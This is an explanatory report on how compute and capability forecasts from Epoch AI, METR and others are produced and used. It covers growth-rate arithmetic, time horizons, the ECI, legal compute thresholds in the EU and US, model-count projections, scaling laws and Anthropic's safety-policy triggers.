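# How compute and capability forecasts are used by AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers

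## What the forecasts are, who publishes them and what counts as using them

AI forecasters estimate how quickly artificial intelligence will develop, mostly by measuring how quickly it has developed so far. They forecast both compute (the computing power that developers buy and use to train their models) and capability (what the models can do). A small number of research organisations publish most of the public figures. AI companies, safety researchers, journalists and governments use these figures for purposes ranging from writing regulations to ordering chips.

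It is hard to find out who has used a given forecast and how, partly because people apply the words "forecast" and "use" to very different things. A forecast can be a spreadsheet or a short story, and using one can mean anything from citing it in a footnote to changing national policy because of it.

### Five kinds of output

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a historical dataset of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, with columns for training compute, cost and hardware. Many of the entries are estimates. Epoch also publishes 90% credible intervals with its figures for how much compute the leading developers use, and it tracks data-centre construction using satellite images and building permits.

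A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch's FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. A benchmark score measures one model's performance and is not a forecast of the next model's.

With enough dated data points, a researcher can fit a trend line, whose slope is a growth rate. The line describes the past, and its slope depends on which starting year and which models the researcher chooses. An extrapolation extends the line past the last data point. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from six years of test results and projected that AI systems would be able to handle month-long software tasks (167 working hours) sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They described the extrapolation as naive.

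A scenario adds assumptions about what will change the trend. Epoch AI projected how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute by tying the count to inputs such as investment and running the calculation for three different futures. Other scenarios are narratives that give dates for events.

The differences between data, fitted trends and forecasts matter when someone claims that a forecast has been influential. A lawyer can copy one row from a dataset without accepting any forecast, and an economist can agree that a fitted trend describes the past but reject it as a prediction for 2030.

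### The producers

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. It says in *Making sense of AI* that it aims to help people understand AI from a neutral perspective. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents complete long tasks on their own. Agents are models that can use tools and run commands over many steps. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both this scenario and extrapolations of METR's data greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and publishes the probabilities they give. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. It built Inspect, the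 open-source software that METR now uses for its own tests.

AI developers also produce capability data. OpenAI publishes figures on how much of its research work its coding agents finish unaided. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that they finish 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at close to twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most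 useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers.

### How a compute trend becomes a forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) The total depends on how many chips run in parallel, how fast each one works and how long the run lasts, all of which have increased. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, the leading models of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

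Turning that into a forecast takes one line of algebra. If compute grows fivefold each year, then after t years it is 5^t times as large. The largest training run therefore goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of ten, when 5^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.303 / 1.609 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

The starting point in this example, 10²⁵ FLOP, is also the threshold the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

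Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 4× to 6× a year. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at 4× and 15 months at 6×, a difference that is tolerable for most purposes. The difference matters more over three years, when compute grows 64-fold at the low rate and 216-fold at the high one. The interval covers only uncertainty about the past rate. Whether that rate will continue is a separate judgement, which depends on money, electricity and chips.

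In an older analysis, Epoch AI put growth at 4–5× a year and explicitly recommended that figure as a baseline for future growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The recommendation turned a measured trend into a forecast.

### Two measures of capability

Capability has no natural unit like the FLOP, so researchers have had to construct one. METR's answer is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

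p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task, t is the time the task takes a human, and e is the constant 2.718... METR estimates h and β for each agent from its results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 should succeed at 50% of attempts on two-hour tasks, 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

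The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the general expression as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) for an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so quoting a time horizon without its success rate leaves out important information.

A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The two hours are how long the work would take a competent newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

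The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different problem. Benchmarks wear out: within months or a few years the best models score near 100%, and no single test can rank both a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Two of the five researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the study, so a developer had a hand in this measure from the start.) The current formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out in full, is again a logistic curve:

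expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model's expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

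METR and Epoch AI use the same curve but measure task difficulty differently. METR measures how long people take to complete a task, so a time horizon is given in hours. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the AI scores, inferring that a benchmark is hard if strong models fail it. An ECI score therefore has no unit, and Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

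Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can really capture what a model can do. For simplicity, they assumed that one could, and found that this assumption predicted benchmark scores fairly well. It is less clear how well it predicts performance on other tasks. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office (the study is listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

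### Growth rates as of November 2026

The compute, chip and ECI figures below are from Epoch's dashboard. The time-horizon figures are from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Quantity | Growth | Measured since | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× a year (doubling every 5.2 months) | 2020 | 5 November 2026 |
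| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | 2024 | 5 November 2026 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | 2023 | 5 November 2026 |
| Best ECI score to date | 14 points a year | September 2024 | 5 November 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | doubling every 196 days | 2019 | January 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | doubling every 131 days | 2023 | January 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | doubling every 89 days | 2024 | January 2026 |

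The last three rows show how much the starting year can affect the trend. Readers can quote METR accurately in support of either a fast trend or a slow one. The ECI has a similar break. Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

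METR's January figures are out of date. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth, and by May it was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. He takes that figure from the news site The Information, so it is third-hand and best treated as tentative.

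Epoch's and METR's measures can be partly checked against each other. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, which is very close to METR's 131 days. Some agreement is expected, though, because the conversion rate came from comparing the two measures. Ho and colleagues used a similar conversion to project their own trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

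Developers' own versions of these measures should be considered separately. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference from Epoch's 14 points a year could reflect faster progress, the later starting date or a different mix of models and tests.

### A ladder of uptake

Uptake is any use of a forecast by someone other than its producer. It comes in degrees, and establishing each degree requires a different kind of evidence.

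Citation is the lowest level of use. It shows that the writer had come across the forecast or a summary of it, but not that they had read it carefully. For example, Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling about every seven. Some claims of use don't reach even this level. Epoch's dashboard carries the line "Trusted by leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind, and governments worldwide" above an offer of advisory services. This is the producer's own advertising, and nobody can check it because it names no leader or document.

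A forecast reaches the next rung when someone uses it as a parameter, meaning that it enters a calculation and a different value would change the result. The evidence is in the method section, the spreadsheet or the code. For example, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, rests several of its hypotheses directly on gaps measured in ECI points. The paper also repeats its main comparisons with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Substituting another measure is a good test of use because it shows how much the result depends on the original measure.

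At the next level up, someone writes the forecast into a rule or a plan. The text of the law, company policy or strategy is necessary evidence of this, but not sufficient. The AI Act's threshold shows that legislators adopted training compute as a unit, but not whether a projection of compute growth helped them settle on 10²⁵ rather than another figure. To show that it did, a historian would need drafting papers, an impact assessment or testimony that connects the forecast to the number.

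A forecast is used in the strongest sense when it changes a decision, meaning that the person or body would have decided differently without it. Good evidence would include a dated record of what they intended before they saw the forecast, a record of what they did afterwards, and some reason to rule out other events in between as the cause.

Such records are rare. Companies and governments seldom publish their deliberations, and Anthropic's redactions show that a developer may withhold evidence even from a report it invited. A new forecast also tends to arrive alongside new models, rivals' spending plans and news coverage, which all push decisions in the same direction. People also look for forecasts to support decisions they have already made. The best-placed witnesses have their own interests, since a producer has reason to exaggerate its influence on funders and a developer has reason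 to be vague about its plans.

A forecast can also influence a decision without being cited, for example if an official changes course after a private briefing. Epoch sells consultations and lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its partners, which is evidence of contact with a government but not of any effect on its decisions. The number of citations a forecast receives is therefore weak evidence of how much influence it had.

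How people use a forecast matters more if it counts as dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A published compute trend could qualify, since it can help a ministry prepare its oversight and also help an investor decide to fund a larger training run.

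## Evidence from laws and government documents

Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have written compute thresholds into AI rules. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or company policy imposes duties. Enforcing these rules requires estimates of training compute in FLOP, the kind of measurement that Epoch AI does. The official record contains little about whether lawmakers looked at such estimates when they chose the thresholds.

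### The American number

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the first compute threshold to take effect. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the cluster.

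A cluster at the order's threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs typically achieve 20% to 60% of the maximum, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. At those rates the run would take between 19 and 58 days. Someone in the administration may well have done this arithmetic, but the order doesn't include it. The order also gives no source for 10²⁶ and doesn't name anyone who proposed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) mentions scholars and AI labs among the supporters of compute thresholds, which helps explain where the idea came from but not why the order used 10²⁶.

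The drafters seem to have chosen the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold with future models in mind. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch's data is xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. The general threshold therefore never applied to a released model that Epoch could identify. It did apply to training runs that companies were still planning or carrying out, so the government may have received confidential reports about some of them.

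In the same order, Biden also told the Department of Energy to develop testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". This was a request for forecasts, but the order doesn't specify whose trends the department should extrapolate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the later Executive Order 14409 as moving federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

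After the order was revoked, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both used its figure of 10²⁶ to define the models they cover. SB 53 also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The simplest explanation is that the state legislators copied the figure from the order. If so, the state laws are poor evidence that anyone in either state government consulted compute data, and they add nothing to what can be learned from the order about the figure's origin.

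### The European number

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

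Neither Article 51, which sets the EU's threshold, nor Recital 111, which explains what counts towards it, gives a source for the number, although some secondary accounts say that the EU adopted Epoch's threshold. Erben and colleagues were writing for the Commission's own science service, yet they wrote only that the EU "likely" set the threshold to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. One of them, Jaime Sevilla, is Epoch's director and would presumably have known if Epoch had supplied the number. Epoch AI does not claim credit for the number in its *2025 impact report* (2026) either, although that report covers only one year's work.

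The guess is plausible. In Epoch's database, only four models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of December 2023, the month the EU's legislators agreed on the Act. They agreed in a trilogue, the closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Days before the last planned round, France, Germany and Italy still opposed the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The 10²⁵ figure came out of this bargaining. The Joint Research Centre's technical study of the rules on general-purpose models cannot be the source, because it started only after the deal.

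ORCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, cited Epoch's data in a position paper meant to influence the trilogue negotiators. The paper proposed a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and pointed out that, by Epoch's count, only seven models exceeded it. The legislators settled on a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁵ FLOP. On the ladder of uptake, the position paper is an example of an advocate using Epoch's count as a parameter. The Act ranks higher, but only because it adopted compute as a unit.

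### How growth erodes a fixed threshold

A compute threshold that covers only the most advanced models in one year covers ordinary ones a few years later. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the EU threshold. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows 46-fold in about 2.4 years (ln 46 / ln 5). Other developers cross the threshold later, as computing power becomes cheaper, and the cumulative number of models above it can only rise.

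In June 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. An error of that size makes no difference to a trend line, but it can determine whether a company has legal duties. Inflection, for instance, had reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and therefore below the threshold. Epoch included the model anyway because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10²⁵ FLOP.

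In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds through the end of 2028. They start from the total stock of computing power available for AI and assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then randomly draw the share of training compute that goes to the year's largest model, usually between 5% and 50%. At most two developers can train a model of that size if the share is 50%, and up to 20 can if it is 5%. In their central case, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten down receive 9%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time filling every size band with models until its compute was used up and then counting how many models exceeded each threshold.

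The table gives their median for the total number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

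To test the method, Kumar and Manning also ran it for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its interval. This test offers only limited support because they had set most of the parameters using data for 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The intervals also don't account for models missing from Epoch's database of notable models, the source of the forecast's historical data. The database covers only models that are heavily cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important, so the true counts are likely to be higher than the medians.

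The forecast has held up so far, though the evidence is limited. Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 models is almost exactly halfway between the forecast medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If all 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the count would already have been 55, well over the median for the end of 2025. Epoch's list contains nothing released after mid-2025, so it cannot be used to check the end-of-year figure.

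Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, though both forecasts rely on the same database. Epoch's three scenarios range from about 10 to about 80 models by the start of 2027, and from 61 to 528 by 2030. The projections rest partly on judgement. Epoch lowered its investment assumptions for the middle and high scenarios after finding that the projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity. It also checked the results against forecasts by 13 of its own staff.

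In early 2025, many people doubted that larger training runs were still worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 reinforced that suspicion. Epoch's low scenario is relevant to this doubt because it assumes that companies finish the clusters they are already building and then investment stops growing. It still projects 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, because new models can keep crossing a fixed threshold even if the largest training runs stop growing.

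In all these forecasts, the counts rise, but the forecasts are much less useful for deciding how many examiners to hire. Erben and colleagues made their own projection from Epoch's data for August 2025 to August 2026, and its intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Can regulators adjust the numbers, and have they?

A regulator with too many models to examine can hire more staff, require less of the safer models or raise the compute threshold. But as algorithms improve, developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator that wanted to catch every model above a fixed level of capability would have to lower the threshold over time. The choice between raising and lowering it depends on whether the purpose is to watch the newest models or to supervise every model capable of a given harm.

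Erben and colleagues chose the first purpose. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their proposal uses the compute trend as a parameter. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it at least doubles in six months, so the regulator must allow for a doubling between reviews. The study was outside experts' advice to the Commission, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position. It does not represent Epoch's position either, although Sevilla is an author, because Epoch makes no policy recommendations.

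Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Their comparison with fixed thresholds slightly overstates this option's advantage, because the counts for fixed thresholds are running totals and these are yearly. Subtracting each year's median from the next shows that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would add about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the moving threshold would still create less work. Its drawback is that a model could fall outside the rules because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the smaller model was just as dangerous as before.

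The Act directs the Commission to amend the EU threshold as technology develops, which it can do without new legislation. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that policymakers were considering a change after the Chinese AI app DeepSeek became prominent in January 2025. In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If it does raise the threshold,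 it will be hard to tell how much the model-count forecasts influenced the decision and how much French and German lobbying did.

In the United States, Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace the 10²⁶ threshold with a considered definition and update it regularly. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology a similar but weaker role. The department recommends each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and the legislature decides.

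### Compute as a proxy for risk

Raising or lowering a compute threshold only makes sense if training compute indicates how dangerous a model could be. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, argues that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for this. It also objects that the EU's thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not single out a particular technique.

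Erben and colleagues support compute thresholds but say the link between training compute and capability is weakening in several ways. Developers can improve a finished model with little extra compute through post-training, which is further training after the main run. They can also let a model spend longer on each question, as OpenAI did with o1, which uses no training compute. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and it is unclear how much of the large model's compute a regulator should count. Compute is also a poor guide to performance on any one task, which limits its use as a measure of risk because a serious danger might come from a single skill, such as designing a pathogen.

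The main reply is that a developer can calculate compute before the model exists. For most language models,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. An outsider who doesn't know N and D can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

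Capability tests cannot give notice before training begins, because there is nothing yet to test. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know a model will cross the compute threshold one to three weeks before the final training run starts. A regulator can learn little about the model's risks at that point, but it gains time to prepare an evaluation.

Supporters also describe the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. This is a good answer to the complaint that many models above the threshold are harmless, since an examiner can clear them. It is less helpful for catching dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk under another part of the AI Act, but only if it knows about the model. Biden's order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but that approach only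 works for dangers that lawmakers have anticipated.

### Official reports and paid advice

Governments and international bodies also use trend data in reports that have no legal force. Epoch AI's list of notable mentions of its work in 2025 includes *Energy and AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and an October 2025 Federal Reserve note on AI competition between advanced economies. Being on the list is enough for a document to count as citing Epoch. The IEA report would rank higher if its projections of electricity demand depended on Epoch's compute trend. An energy ministry that used those projections to plan power stations would then be relying on the trend indirectly, probably without knowing that it came from Epoch. The Federal Reserve note is staff research, so it would not be a central bank decision even if it included calculations based on Epoch's data.

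The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to summarise research for governments, so one would expect it to cite trend data. A citation there is therefore weak evidence that any government acted on the data.

Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch that he and his colleagues relied heavily on its database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's for a report on national strategy. He said the report informed conversations with senior policymakers, but he did not claim that those conversations changed German policy. This is an example of use as a parameter, though the account comes from a satisfied user whom Epoch chose to quote.

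Some governments have paid Epoch for advice. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and technical consultations in 2026 for the EU AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act. Epoch's impact report also names the UK AI Security Institute as a client and mentions briefings for members of the US Congress. Payment is better evidence that an official wanted the information than a footnote is, but the work for the AI Office came too late to have influenced the choice of the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch says it cannot always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics.

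The UK AI Security Institute also produces its own trend estimates, including one of how fast AI systems' cyber capabilities are improving. This would count as uptake only when another part of government used the estimate, for example to decide how much to spend on cyber defence. A department could plan around a capability trend in this way without citing Epoch or METR.

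## Evidence from AI developers' own documents

AI developers decide how much compute to use for a model and when to release it, so forecasts can affect AI development more directly through them than through regulators. They publish technical reports, safety policies, essays and system cards, the documents on testing and safeguards that accompany a new model. These publications show developers using forecasts to plan training runs, to judge whether a model has become dangerous, and to argue publicly about how fast AI should develop.

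### How a scaling law predicts a training run

The largest training runs are so expensive that developers can rarely repeat one. They therefore train a series of small models first and fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results to predict how a much larger run will turn out.

A scaling law predicts loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token of a text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The developer averages this over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%.

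OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used an equation with compute as the only input:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the equation L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to the losses of small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, then put GPT-4's compute into the equation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and reported that the final loss matched it closely.

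A model's skills are harder to predict than its loss. OpenAI also successfully forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of its compute. But on a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI made this forecast for its own use. It didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders couldn't check the prediction or apply the fitted equation to their own runs.

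### The Chinchilla law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed scaling law, which they used to choose the size of a model called Chinchilla. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

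L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is again the loss that no amount of compute removes. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can only reduce one penalty by increasing the other. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute in either direction would make no difference, which gives

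N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. DeepMind also estimated the best division using two methods that don't rely on this equation. These suggested about 20 tokens per parameter, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

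The fitted equation gave a different answer, about 70 tokens per parameter, which means a much smaller model trained on much more data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues, all at Epoch AI, tried to explain the difference. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 models and left five out of the main fit because those had been trained on extremely little data for their size.

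| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

Most of the poor fit came from rounding. The DeepMind paper reported β as 0.28, but the comments in its source file contained the more precise value, 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is the exponent of a very large number. For a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13% too high.

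The other error was in DeepMind's optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting values. The team had averaged the errors across models instead of adding them up, and the program stopped before it had finished searching. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why DeepMind had reported an implausibly narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

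The corrected equation agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. For Chinchilla it gives a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

With the same compute but 70 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 37 billion parameters and be trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss would be 1.9783. The gap in loss is small, but closing it would take about 17% more compute, which is expensive on a large run.

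Besiroglu and colleagues say that DeepMind's original findings informed Google's Gemini models and probably many others, but they name no developer that changed a training run because of their correction. The correction gave developers little reason to change anything, since it supported the ratio that DeepMind had already used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion about DeepMind's advice. A large developer can also fit a scaling law to its own runs, which are better evidence about its next model than data points from another company's chart.

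A more precise scaling law could still save developers money. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers wrote that narrowing this range beforehand would save a meaningful fraction of the compute. Epoch AI cites its own scaling-law research as an example of work that may help advance AI.

### Thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy

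Developers use trends in their safety policies to decide when to test a model and what counts as a dangerous change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique reaches the same loss with half the operations, a run that uses it counts as twice as much compute.

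Version 2, from October 2024, kept the fourfold step as one trigger for a full assessment. It also set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on Anthropic's estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Growth would meet the threshold if a single year brought two years' worth at that rate, which is 35², or roughly a thousandfold. The company's rule therefore depends on its estimate of the growth rate, and an estimate of 20-fold would have made the threshold 400-fold. At 35-fold a year, effective compute quadruples every 4.7 months, so the fourfold rule would require testing that often.

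Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised the policy around regular Risk Reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold may therefore have less effect on what Anthropic does.

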